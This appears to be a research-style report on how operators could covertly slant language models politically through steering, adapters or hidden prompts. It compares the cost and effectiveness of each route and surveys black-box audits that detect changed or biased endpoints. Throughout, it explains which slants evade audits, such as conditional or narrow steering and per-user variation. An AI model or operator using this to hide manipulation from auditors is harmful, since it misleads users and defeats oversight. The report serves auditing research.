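Frank's experiments came closer to making a model lose a particular topic, though by accident. He removed a direction that separated prompts sensitive to the Chinese government from matched controls. Qwen3-8B stopped refusing, but only 1% of its 96 answers were accurate. Another 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date, 19% were incoherent and 14% lost the topic. The model described Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and Waterloo instead of the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief period of permitted criticism in China in the 1950s.

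Frank concludes that Qwen3-8B stores its knowledge of these events together with the signal that they are sensitive. In three other models, the same operation produced no wrong events, and accurate answers rose from 47% to 53%, which is only two more answers out of the 32 in each condition.

The strength of the intervention may also explain the errors in Qwen3-8B. Frank multiplied the removed component by 2 to 20, whereas ordinary erasure uses a factor of 1. At a factor of 8, a hidden state with a projection of 1 ends up at −7, so the operation reverses and enlarges the signal. Removing a safety-related direction from the same model produced no wrong events, which suggests that strength alone isn't the cause. But the political prompts may have had much smaller projections on that direction, which would have made the actual change smaller.

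Neither study tried to erase a single political topic, such as one protest or one party, and then check what the model could still say about it. Yadav and colleagues erased politics as a whole, and Frank was trying to remove censorship. Erasing one event would require contrasting it with closely similar events, because a contrast with unrelated prompts would also capture what the event shares with other protests or with the rest of Chinese history. The wrong dates in Frank's results suggest how a partial success might look to a user, who would notice an answer about Pearl Harbor but could easily miss the wrong year in an otherwise normal account of Tiananmen.

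## Is steering cheaper than retraining, fine-tuning or a hidden prompt?

Steering costs far less than retraining a model, but little or no less than training a small adapter or writing a hidden prompt. A hidden prompt is the cheapest option, and in a large benchmark prompting also worked much better than a simple steering vector. Newer steering methods match prompts on some tests, but they need much the same kind of training as an adapter.

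Besides steering, an operator has three ways to give a model a political slant. Training from scratch on chosen texts builds the slant into a new model. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further and changes some or all of its weights, whereas steering leaves them unchanged. The operator can also tell the model to favour one side in a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's message and is usually hidden from the user.

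### What each route has to store

The usual cheap form of fine-tuning is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes a weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product adjusts it:

W' = W + sBA

The number s scales the adjustment. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096, where r is the rank. At rank 16, B and A together have 131,072 entries, compared with 16.8 million in W. An operator can keep the pair, called an adapter, as a separate file or add it permanently to the weights.

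Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Tam and Gurgurov and colleagues steered, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, and each number normally takes two bytes. An adapter on two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in every layer has 131,072 numbers per matrix, or about 8.4 million in total.

| Item | Numbers | Size | Size of 1,000 different slants |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, 93 tokens | n/a | 0.4 KB | 0.4 MB |
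| Steering vector at one layer | 4,096 | 8 KB | 8 MB |
| Rank-16 adapter | 8.4 million | 17 MB | 17 GB |
| Full weights | 8 billion | 16 GB | 16 TB |

The prompt length is the average in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), a study of how to train steering vectors, and the prompt's size is calculated at four characters per token. A steering vector is about 2,000 times smaller than the adapter, but the prompt is about 20 times smaller than the vector. Steering in more places takes more storage, and the 256 attention-head vectors that Gurgurov and colleagues used total about 64 KB.

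These differences in size rarely matter, because a 17 MB adapter takes up only as much space as a few photographs. They would matter to an operator who wanted thousands of slants, perhaps one for each group of users, but even then the adapters would fit on an ordinary disk.

### Data and computing time

Building a language model from scratch can easily cost millions, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers. A developer that is training a new model anyway could add a slant by changing the mix of training texts at little extra cost, but it wouldn't know how strong the slant was until training finished. Everyone else can download a finished model for free, so training a new one just to slant it makes no sense.

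Early work on ideological fine-tuning used thousands of examples. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make a left-wing model from 34,434 snippets of text (7.6 million tokens) and a right-wing one from 31,848 (6.8 million tokens). Both models moved to the intended side on four political tests.

Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, trained rank-16 adapters for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on a single GPU. They drew 9,000 right-leaning examples from Truth Social and 11,000 left-leaning ones from Reddit, and had a larger model filter the posts and write a matching instruction for each. Raw posts are badly structured and inconsistent in style, which can make a fine-tuned model unreliable, so the researchers also had the larger model write 2,800 right-leaning and 2,300 left-leaning examples, each pairing a preferred answer with one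 to avoid. Models trained on these wrote fuller and better organized replies.

Later studies confirm that fine-tuning takes little hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning four models on six political topics with one 48 GB GPU. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat needed only 50 to 200 question-and-answer pairs per model, written with help from a stronger language model. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and trained 16 adapters for Gemma-3 12B to check the results on an open model. Training all 16 took about 1.3 hours on one H100 GPU, or roughly five minutes each.

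A steering vector takes a similar amount of work to make. Kim and colleagues used 552 short prompts whose labels were already public. The outputs of all 1,024 attention heads in Llama 2 for those prompts would fill only about 145 MB. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of controlling language models, used 144 examples per concept. Each example cost less than $0.00006 to generate, for a total of less than a cent per concept.

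Steering looks much more resource-intensive in Tam's work, partly because her totals include work that steering didn't require. Her full pipeline took more than 50 hours on one H200 GPU and about 7 TB of disk space, and she used more than 1,000 GPU hours while developing it. The 50 hours include training 70 sparse autoencoders, which she needed to interpret the partisan direction but not to steer with it. Most of the disk space held hidden states from every layer. The last-token states from layer 18 alone, where she steered, would take about 1.6 GB.

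Steering itself would have needed about 15 minutes on one GPU, assuming that a tweet averages 60 tokens and the GPU sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Her 190,491 tweets would then contain about 11 million tokens, and an 8-billion-parameter model performs roughly 16 billion operations per token, for a total of 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. Fitting a probe at one layer adds little time. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, reading the tweets would cost about 75 cents, one of Graham and colleagues' adapters about 25 cents, and Tam's full pipeline about $150.

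Testing takes more tokens than training. Graham and colleagues used about 3.2 million tokens to train their 22 final GPT-4.1 models, but about 199 million to test and grade those models and the baselines. They used even more on earlier versions of the datasets and models. An operator who wants to slant the answers measurably without users noticing would have to do this kind of testing with any of the four methods.

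| | Training from scratch | Adapter | Steering | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | A full body of training text | 50–200 examples (Graham and colleagues) to 11,000 (Agiza and colleagues) | 144 examples (Wu and colleagues) or 552 prompts (Kim and colleagues) | None, or a few examples |
| Computing time | Costs in the millions (*From Tokens To Agents*) | About 5 minutes on one GPU (Graham and colleagues) | Probably minutes; 50+ hours with full analysis (Tam) | None |
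| Storage, 8B model | 16 GB | 17 MB | 8 KB | 0.4 KB |
| Skill | A specialist team | Standard training tools | Work on the model's internals | Clear writing |
| Access | A training cluster | The weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service | The hidden states | The system prompt |
| Running cost | None extra | None once merged into the weights | Almost none | About 93 tokens per request (*Towards Steering without Sacrifice*) |
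| Reversal | Replace the model | Remove the adapter | Set the strength to zero | Delete the text |

Steering clearly saves money only by avoiding the running cost of a prompt. If a request and its answer come to 1,000 tokens, a 93-token prompt adds about 9% to the tokens the model must process. Steering at one layer takes 4,096 additions per token, which is negligible beside the 16 billion operations the model already performs. But serving software can reduce the cost of a fixed prompt by processing it once and reusing the result. Most commercial chatbots also have a system prompt already, so a political instruction might add only a sentence to it.

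### Does steering make covert tuning cheaper?

Claims that steering takes few resources often compare it with the most demanding alternative. Gurgurov and colleagues call their method lightweight because it doesn't require full fine-tuning. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) describes fine-tuning as needing a lot of compute and usually a lot of human-labelled data. That description fits full fine-tuning better than it fits an adapter trained in five minutes on 200 machine-written answers.

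Steering also doesn't increase the number of people who can slant a model. Anyone who controls the hidden states can also write the system prompt, and can almost always train an adapter. Many people can do those things but can't steer. A business that builds a chatbot on a closed model can write the system prompt, and may be able to fine-tune the model too, as Rozado did through OpenAI and as Graham and colleagues did.

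So steering makes covert tuning cheaper only for an operator who would otherwise have trained a whole model or fine-tuned every weight, and that operator already had two cheaper options. The stronger case for steering would have to be that it works better or gives more control.

### How well steering works beside prompts and adapters

Wu and colleagues compared the methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from lists of sparse-autoencoder features, and an example is the Golden Gate Bridge. The steered model answered ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with the concept, and a language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

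3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. The measure therefore penalizes steering that is too weak to change the answer or so strong that it ruins the answer. For each steering method and concept, the researchers tried 14 strengths, chose the best on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

| Method | Steering score, 0–2 | Concept detection, AUC |
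|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | n/a |
| LoRA adapter | 0.615 | n/a |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The benchmark counts LoReFT as fine-tuning, although LoReFT trains a small edit to the hidden states and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The boundary between fine-tuning and steering is therefore blurred. Full fine-tuning scored 0.676, but only on the smaller model and 20 of the concepts.

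In AxBench, linear probes were among the worst methods for steering toward a concept, although they were among the best for detecting one. Kim and colleagues and Tam both steered with probe coefficients, so they might have got better results from the same data by training a vector for steering. The AxBench result applies most directly to Tam, who also steered the residual stream at one layer.

Prompting had a greater advantage over steering on the larger model. Prompts averaged 0.71 on the smaller Gemma and 1.07 on the larger one, while steering with the difference of means averaged 0.24 on both. Larger models follow instructions better, so the gap may be even wider in commercial systems, though results from two small models can't establish a trend.

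AxBench also doesn't measure covert slant. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their concept lists favor particular words and miss higher-level ideas. The grader rewards answers that plainly contain the concept, but a covert operator would prefer a fluent, relevant answer with a slight slant, and weak steering may be enough to produce one.

### Later methods that change the ranking

Heyman and Vandeputte reversed the ranking by copying a prompt's effect on the model's hidden states. They took a reply the model had written under a steering prompt, computed its hidden states with and without the prompt, and subtracted one set from the other. Unlike an ordinary steering vector, the prompt strongly changed the hidden states of some tokens and hardly affected others.

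Their method lets the push vary:

h' = h + αλ(h)z, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

Here z is the steering vector, w is a list of numbers and b is an offset. Together, w and b set how strongly each token is pushed. A token gets one and a half times the standard push if w·h + b is 1.5, and no push if it is −0.7. The researchers trained z, w and b at every layer to make the steered hidden states match those the prompt had produced. Storing these values for Llama 3.1 8B would take about 0.5 MB, which is more than a single vector needs but much less than the adapter does.

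| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Best LoRA variant | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Trained vectors, all layers, equal push | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Trained vectors, all layers, varying push | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Most of the improvement over the difference of means comes from training the vectors and steering at every layer, since even an equal push comes close to the prompt or beats it. On the larger model, steering beats prompting by only a small margin. The steering strength was also tuned for each concept, while the prompt was not, so an operator who tried 14 wordings and kept the best might restore the prompt's lead. On the smaller model, the answers also became noticeably less relevant to the question.

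Results on other tasks were mixed. Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models toward flattery, malice and making things up, which are closer to a political slant than a bridge is. At equal coherence, the new method scored 92.5, 96.4 and 83.9 out of 100 for showing the trait, compared with 91.5, 95.7 and 71.6 for prompts and about 30 for a one-layer difference of means. On instructions about answer format, the method's strongest version beat the prompt in only one of four models.

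Getting these gains uses up most of the compute that steering saves over adapters. A difference of means only requires running the model and averaging its activations, but the stronger vectors, like adapters, need many rounds of training through the model. The method also needs a working prompt to imitate, which the operator must write first but can discard once the vectors are trained.

In two other studies, steering came close to LoRA adapters but did not match them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that sparse-autoencoder features can come close to LoRA on AxBench when a supervised procedure selects and labels them. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tests a "shift adapter", apparently a trained offset to the hidden states, on 500 of the benchmark's concepts. The shift adapter scored 0.867 and a rank-8 LoRA scored 0.914. The test used shorter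 answers and different instructions from the original benchmark, so only the difference between the two scores is informative.

### Prompts and fine-tuning on political questions

Graham and colleagues offer a political version of the comparison, though without steering. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 right- or left-leaning answers about economics. They then gave the original model a system prompt containing five of the same examples, or one describing an economist with the desired outlook. A language model graded the answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The unmodified model scored 0.54 on new economics questions, and the table gives the changes from the unmodified model's scores:

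| Method | New economics questions | Criminal justice | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right: fine-tuning | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.22 |
| Right: five examples in the prompt | −0.22 | +0.11 | −0.11 |
| Right: described outlook | −0.35 | n/a | n/a |
| Left: fine-tuning | +0.26 | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Left: five examples in the prompt | +0.22 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| Left: described outlook | +0.13 | n/a | n/a |

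On economics, a prompt with five examples did almost as well as fine-tuning on 200. Describing the political outlook produced the largest shift to the right, but the researchers found that it changed the tone more than the underlying ideology. On other subjects, fine-tuning moved the model much further right than the examples did, but about as far left.

Graham and colleagues treat this spread as a danger of fine-tuning, since a company might train a model on business advice and unintentionally change its views on crime. A covert operator who wants a general slant could use the spread to get one from a narrow dataset with no openly political content. But the spread could also produce answers that attract attention. When asked open questions about social groups, the right-leaning economics model gave extreme answers in 28% of samples, while the original model gave none. Mixing in an equal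 amount of ordinary training data reduced the spread, especially for the right-leaning model.

The comparison also somewhat understates what prompts can do. The five examples covered only economics, and an operator who also wanted conservative views on crime could ask for them in another sentence.

### What steering adds, and what it takes away

Steering lets the operator set the strength of the slant with a number. The operator can raise α from 2 to 2.5 and test the result, although the change will still shift some answers more than others. A hidden prompt can describe the strength in words such as "slight" or "strong", but their effect depends on the model. Adapters can be scaled in a similar way through s in the LoRA formula, so numerical control is an advantage mainly over prompts.

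Steering can treat each user or request differently, but this is a smaller advantage than it seems, because a server can just as easily insert a different system prompt each time, and many serving programs can switch adapters. Targeting users through steering does take less storage, and it lets the strength of the slant vary smoothly between them.

Steering's clearest advantage over a hidden prompt is that a steering vector contains no text to leak. A user may persuade a model to repeat its system prompt, and some operators' hidden instructions have become public. Heyman and Vandeputte also note that malicious input can override a prompt. A user can't cancel a steering vector by telling the model to ignore earlier instructions. An adapter has the same advantage, so an operator who fears a leak could use one instead of steering.

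Steering also takes work beyond storing the vectors. A busy server processes requests from many users together, so steering each user differently means adding a different vector to each request in the group. The arithmetic is simple, but the serving software has to support it. A vector is also specific to one model. When the operator moves to a new version, they have to find the direction again and retest the layer and strength, whereas the old system prompt will usually work with few changes.

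The harder problem with steering is the quality of the text. In AxBench, every increase in steering strength made the answers less relevant to the instructions, whichever method produced the vector. Fine-tuning did less measurable harm in Graham and colleagues' experiments. GPT-4.1 solved 94.6% of a set of school mathematics problems before training, 94.1% after right-leaning economics training and 94.5% after the left-leaning version. Mathematics scores are a poor measure of political writing, but Kim and colleagues' strongest steering left most of the text incoherent. An operator can avoid that by steering less strongly, which also weakens the slant, or by combining methods. Heyman and Vandeputte found that when they added one of their steering vectors to a prompt, the rate at which Gemma-2-9B followed format instructions rose from 85.7% to 93.1%, with almost no loss of coherence.

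## Can outsiders detect a steered model from its answers?

Outsiders can often detect that a model leans politically or that it has changed, but the answers alone can't show that steering was the cause, because fine-tuning or a hidden prompt can produce the same replies. In a black-box audit, the auditor questions the model without access to its weights or hidden states. The auditor can then grade the replies for slant or compare them with replies from a reference version of the model.

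### Grading open-ended answers for slant

OpenAI and Anthropic both published political audits in late 2025. The audits grade free-text answers instead of multiple-choice ones, which avoids the main objection to the Political Compass Test.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics drawn from American party platforms and cultural issues. The five range from an emotionally charged liberal prompt to an emotionally charged conservative one. OpenAI's own GPT-5 thinking model grades each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It looks for answers that dismiss the user's viewpoint, amplify the user's slant, present political opinions as the model's own, cover only one side, or refuse a political question without good reason.

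The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero, so a small positive score does not prove a slant. The scale also does not measure direction, so a model pushed left could get the same score as one pushed right.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because few conversations are about politics. If one response in 200 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones.

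Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same request from opposite sides, such as an essay for and an essay against a party's health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether both replies show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence, so three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. It also records whether the replies acknowledge opposing views and whether the tested model refuses.

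| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledges opposing views | Refuses | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | n/a | n/a | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | n/a | n/a | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% | Yes |

The audit compares each reply with its opposite, so each pair provides its own baseline. This should expose a steering vector that strengthens one side's essays and weakens the other's. It could miss a slant that affects both replies equally, for example if both rely on statistics from the same partisan source.

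Both companies used their own models as graders, and Anthropic was also ranking its products against competitors'. Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by repeating part of the grading with GPT-5. The two models agreed on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. But the two models could agree and still be wrong, because they may share a mistaken idea of what a balanced answer looks like.

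The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Someone covertly steering a model might want such replies on unwelcome topics, so the choice of grader can affect whether the steering is detected.

Both audits focus on American politics, and Anthropic's covers only single replies to short prompts. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures might give quite different results. Andrew Hall of Stanford Graduate School of Business and two coauthors instead had users judge how slanted the answers were. Users' perceptions are a reasonable guide to whether they will trust a model, but users can't notice that an answer omits something they don't know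 about.

### An audit of steered models

Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues tested how far an audit's result depends on what it measures. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, they steered models with emotion vectors and gave them the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice questionnaire. In Mistral 7B, positive emotions pushed answers on individual policies to the left and negative emotions to the right. But the ranking of the parties that best matched the model's answers did not change in any of the 84 steered conditions.

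Small changes in a model's answers can easily leave its party ranking unchanged. If a model agrees with one party on 25 of 40 statements and with the next on 19, changing two answers can narrow the gap from six to two but can't reverse the order. An auditor who looked only at the ranking would conclude that steering had no political effect.

The other two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, gave locked answers on 89% and 95% of the statements, so the questionnaire could hardly detect a shift in them. Steering might still change their essays.

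### Why a lean doesn't show intent

Neither a quiz score nor an audit score can show whether anyone chose a model's slant. Llama 4's score of 66% might reflect its training, its system prompt or the grader's standards. Anthropic found that system prompts can appreciably change even-handedness, so the scores apply to each model as configured for the test. Hall and his coauthors also found that a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral.

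A good score doesn't rule out deliberate steering either, because a company could improve its score by secretly steering its model toward the centre. An auditor looking for evidence of a deliberate change can start by checking whether the model still behaves like the version the company claims to offer.

### Comparing a served model with a reference

Many companies offer access to the same open-weight models through an API, which lets other programs send prompts and receive replies. Customers can't see which weights the company runs. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected replies to the same prompts from the published weights and from the API, then used a statistical test to check whether both sets could come from the same distribution.

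Their test compares texts position by position. "Left" and "lift", for example, match in three of four positions, for a similarity of 0.75. The statistic is

D = (average similarity within the reference replies) + (average similarity within the endpoint's replies) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

If the average similarity is 0.30 between replies within each set and 0.24 between replies from different sets, D is 0.12. If the two models are the same, D should be close to zero. Simulations with the reference model show how large D can get by chance.

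With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against several distortions, meaning it detected a real difference about three times in four. The distortions included watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical mark to the text, and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on code and tested it on continuations of Wikipedia articles.

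Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. The test did not show why, and an endpoint could fail for ordinary reasons such as quantization or a wrongly implemented setting.

Later tests need fewer or shorter replies, or different access:

- *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one reply per prompt from the endpoint and ranks it against many replies from the reference model. If the models match, every rank should be equally likely. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, the auditor must run the reference model locally and read its token probabilities.
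- *You've Changed* (2025) compares text samples taken from one service at different times. It can detect changes caused by subtle prompt injection, in which someone slips extra instructions into the model's input.
- *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but only where the service reveals the probabilities of its tokens.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) achieved similar sensitivity using only the first token of each reply. The method looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place. A model divides its token scores by a setting called the temperature, T, before turning them into probabilities, so a difference of δ between two scores gives odds of exp(δ/T). At T = 0.01, a tie gives even odds, but a change of 0.05 in one score gives odds of about 148 to 1. A tiny change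 inside the model can therefore turn a mixture of two first tokens into the same token almost every time.

The researchers use five such prompts and sample each three times per check. In tests on altered open models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing the equivalent of $2.20 a year. They also monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One change matched the provider's public notice that it had redirected users of a Mistral model to a different, larger model.

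Comparing an endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones doesn't require published weights, so it works for closed models too. But it can't detect a slant that was already there when monitoring began.

### A sensitive test with many possible explanations

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an endpoint is running the advertised model by looking at how it makes arbitrary choices. When asked to pick a random number, for example, different models favour different numbers. The researchers ask five such questions 50 times each, 250 requests in all, and compare the pattern of choices with a stored pattern from an endpoint they trust. Across 16 models, the test reliably distinguished the advertised model from a substitute. Auditing each of the four models they priced cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

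The researchers also tested endpoints that served the right model with different settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the audits under minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt. DeepSeek Flash failed almost every audit when the researchers told it to answer directly or in lower case. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit under the largest changes, which included giving it a persona.

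This sensitivity could help an auditor discover an undisclosed system prompt. But Miao and colleagues say an auditor can't tell from the test alone whether a difference comes from another model, a search tool or some other change in how the provider serves the model.

| Test | Reference | What the auditor needs | Changes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Published weights | Text replies from both versions | Quantization, watermarking, fine-tuning, other models |
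| *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* | Published weights | Text replies and the reference model's probabilities | Substituted models, a hidden system prompt |
| *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* | The same service earlier | Token probabilities from the service | Fine-tuning, pruning, random noise |
| Chauvin and colleagues | The same service earlier | The first token of each reply | Fine-tuning, pruning, random noise |
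| Miao and colleagues | A trusted endpoint | Text replies from both endpoints | Other models, changed prompts and settings |

The main experiments of Gao, Chauvin, Miao and their colleagues did not include activation steering, so its detection rate is unknown. Their tests may work on steering that applies to every prompt, because it changes the hidden states whatever the subject, much as fine-tuning on computer code changed Gao and colleagues' Wikipedia texts. A strong political vector could plausibly break a near-tie between two tokens or change which number a model gives most often. Whether a mild one would do so needs to be tested.

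Conditional steering is harder to detect because the model computes exactly the same numbers as the original unless a prompt triggers the steering. A test that never raises the targeted topic can't detect the change, no matter how many replies it collects.

To detect steering by comparison, an auditor needs answers from an unsteered version of the model. If a developer steers a closed model on its own official service, outsiders may have no such version to query. Even if an auditor finds no steering in the answers it receives, other users may be getting steered ones, because an operator can vary steering from one request to the next.

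### Finding the topics a model refuses

Refusals are easier to recognize than slanted answers, but an auditor first has to think of the right topic. Rager, Wendler and colleagues automated this search in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025). Their program writes the start of the model's reply to get it to list sensitive topics. It then writes six requests about each topic and counts the topic as refused if the model refuses at least half of them. It uses each refused topic to find related ones.

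The researchers measured coverage on Tulu 3 8B, whose safety training data are public. The program found 30 of the 36 topics the model had been trained to refuse, according to the results table (the abstract gives 31). Asking the model for a list found 28. The program was more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, where it found refusals on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government that direct questions had missed.

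Rager and colleagues also tested R1-1776, a version of DeepSeek's model that Perplexity had retrained to remove censorship. The full-precision model answered politically sensitive questions, but a copy quantized to 8 bits refused questions on ten groups of topics. Perplexity's public service had been running the quantized copy, and the company fixed the problem by April 2025. An auditor who had seen only the refusals might have suspected Perplexity of deliberate censorship, but quantization, an ordinary way to cut costs, had brought the old behaviour back.

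The researchers say their method can't identify the source of a refusal. It also requires a service that lets the user write the beginning of the model's reply, which most popular services did not allow at the time.

The method may also miss topics that an operator blocked by steering the model after training. The program relies on the model to suggest topics, and there is no obvious reason the model would list such a topic as forbidden. The program might still reach the topic through a related one, and its six requests would then reveal the refusal. But because the program looks for refusals, it would miss a topic on which the model deflects smoothly or gives an official line.

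### How many answers an audit needs

Random variation between replies limits every audit. Suppose a model gives one-sided answers on a topic 50% of the time and an auditor wants to detect a rise to 60%. The number of answers needed from each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The result is 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385 answers per version.

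A narrow slant is much harder to find in an overall average. If the change affects one topic in a hundred and the auditor pools all the answers, the rate rises only from 50% to 50.1%. Because the formula squares the gap, a gap a hundred times smaller requires ten thousand times as many answers, or about 3.9 million per version.

Testing each of the 100 topics separately takes 385 answers per topic, or 38,500 in total. But with a 5% false-alarm rate, about five of the 99 unaffected topics would appear to have changed. A standard correction, which Gao and colleagues applied to their audits, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This raises the requirement from 385 to about 916 answers per topic.

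| Audit | Answers per version | Cost for both versions |
|---|---|---|
| One suspected topic | 385 | $2 |
| 100 topics, tested separately | 38,500 | $230 |
| 100 topics, corrected for false alarms | 91,600 | $550 |
| 100 topics, pooled | 3.9 million | $24,000 |

The costs are based on 300 tokens per answer at $10 per million tokens, the price Miao and colleagues list for GPT-6 Sol, and exclude grading. A newspaper or a university can afford a topic-by-topic audit. Choosing the hundred topics is harder, because an audit of taxes and immigration would not detect a slant on one court case.

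By the same arithmetic, a narrow slant barely changes an overall bias score. OpenAI's audit has 100 topics, so if the average score on one of them jumped from 0.1 to 0.6, the overall score would rise by only 0.005, one sixth of the gap between o3 and GPT-4o.

Grading errors further increase the number of answers an auditor needs. If the grader misjudges one answer in ten in each direction, a true rise from 50% to 60% looks like a rise from 50% to 58%, and the auditor needs about 606 answers instead of 385. The auditor also has to vary the wording of the questions, because a steering vector can have no effect on some prompts and the opposite effect on others. Even a precise result from 385 replies to one question is therefore a poor guide to the topic as a whole.

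General tests for change need no more than 250 replies because they can use any difference, including a changed preference for a number. They don't show whether the difference is political. An auditor could run such a test first and save the topic-by-topic audit for services where it detects a change, although it might miss a narrow conditional change.

### Why the answers can't identify steering

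Even with unlimited samples, a black-box auditor can learn only how likely a model is to give each reply to each prompt. If two methods produce the same probabilities, the auditor cannot tell which was used. This can happen with steering, because building a constant steering vector into a model's weights can produce exactly the same probabilities as adding the vector while the model runs.

Steering vectors that imitate a prompt, like those of Heyman and Vandeputte, would produce replies similar to those the prompt itself produces. An auditor who found the slant could not tell from the text whether the operator had used steering or a prompt.

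Miao and colleagues can sometimes identify which model has replaced the advertised one. In simulations, they picked the right substitute 98% of the time using five replies to each of five questions. But they were choosing from a list of known models whose typical answers they had already recorded. To recognize a steered model this way, an auditor would need recorded answers from the same model steered with a similar vector, layer and strength. The method also picks the best match on the list even if the true cause isn't on it.

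Models invent details even when they aren't steered, so Tam's invented quotations aren't a clear sign of steering. Gao and colleagues print a sample in which the unmodified Llama 3 8B completes a reference to the same book of interviews in different ways, giving the publisher and year as Pocket Books and 1981 in one reply and St. Martin's Press and 1990 in another.

Invented quotations would be useful evidence of steering only if steered models produced them much more often than unsteered ones. Suppose 30% of steered replies and 20% of unsteered replies contained one, and an auditor thought there was a 10% chance that the model was steered. Finding an invented quotation in one reply would raise that chance to only about 14%. Consistently quoting speakers from one political side would be better evidence of a slant, but a hidden prompt asking for conservative sources could produce the same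 pattern.

Loss of fluency is a similarly weak sign of steering. Very strong steering can make a model repeat itself or trail off, but so can other changes. Gao and colleagues found that a heavily quantized Llama 3.1 8B sometimes answered programming questions with a word followed by a string of exclamation marks. Fluent text is no evidence against steering either, because moderate steering can shift a model's position without disrupting its prose.

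A hidden prompt is the only cause of a slant that a model's replies may reveal directly, and only if the prompt leaks. The auditor would still need to confirm that the leaked text is genuine, since a model can invent a system prompt. Failure to extract a prompt isn't evidence of steering, because a fine-tuned model has no such text to reveal either. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes training models to report a steering vector in their own computation, but an outsider who can only send prompts can't train a model this way.

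## Can inspection of the model, or the model itself, reveal the steering?

Inspection can reveal steering if the inspector can examine the place where the operator applied it. Adding a vector while the model runs doesn't change the weight files, so an inspector needs the hidden states from the running service. Steering or erasure built into the weights does change them, and is easiest to find by comparing them with the original weights. Researchers have also trained models to report vectors in their own hidden states, but a covert operator has no reason to deploy such a model.

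### Where the change sits

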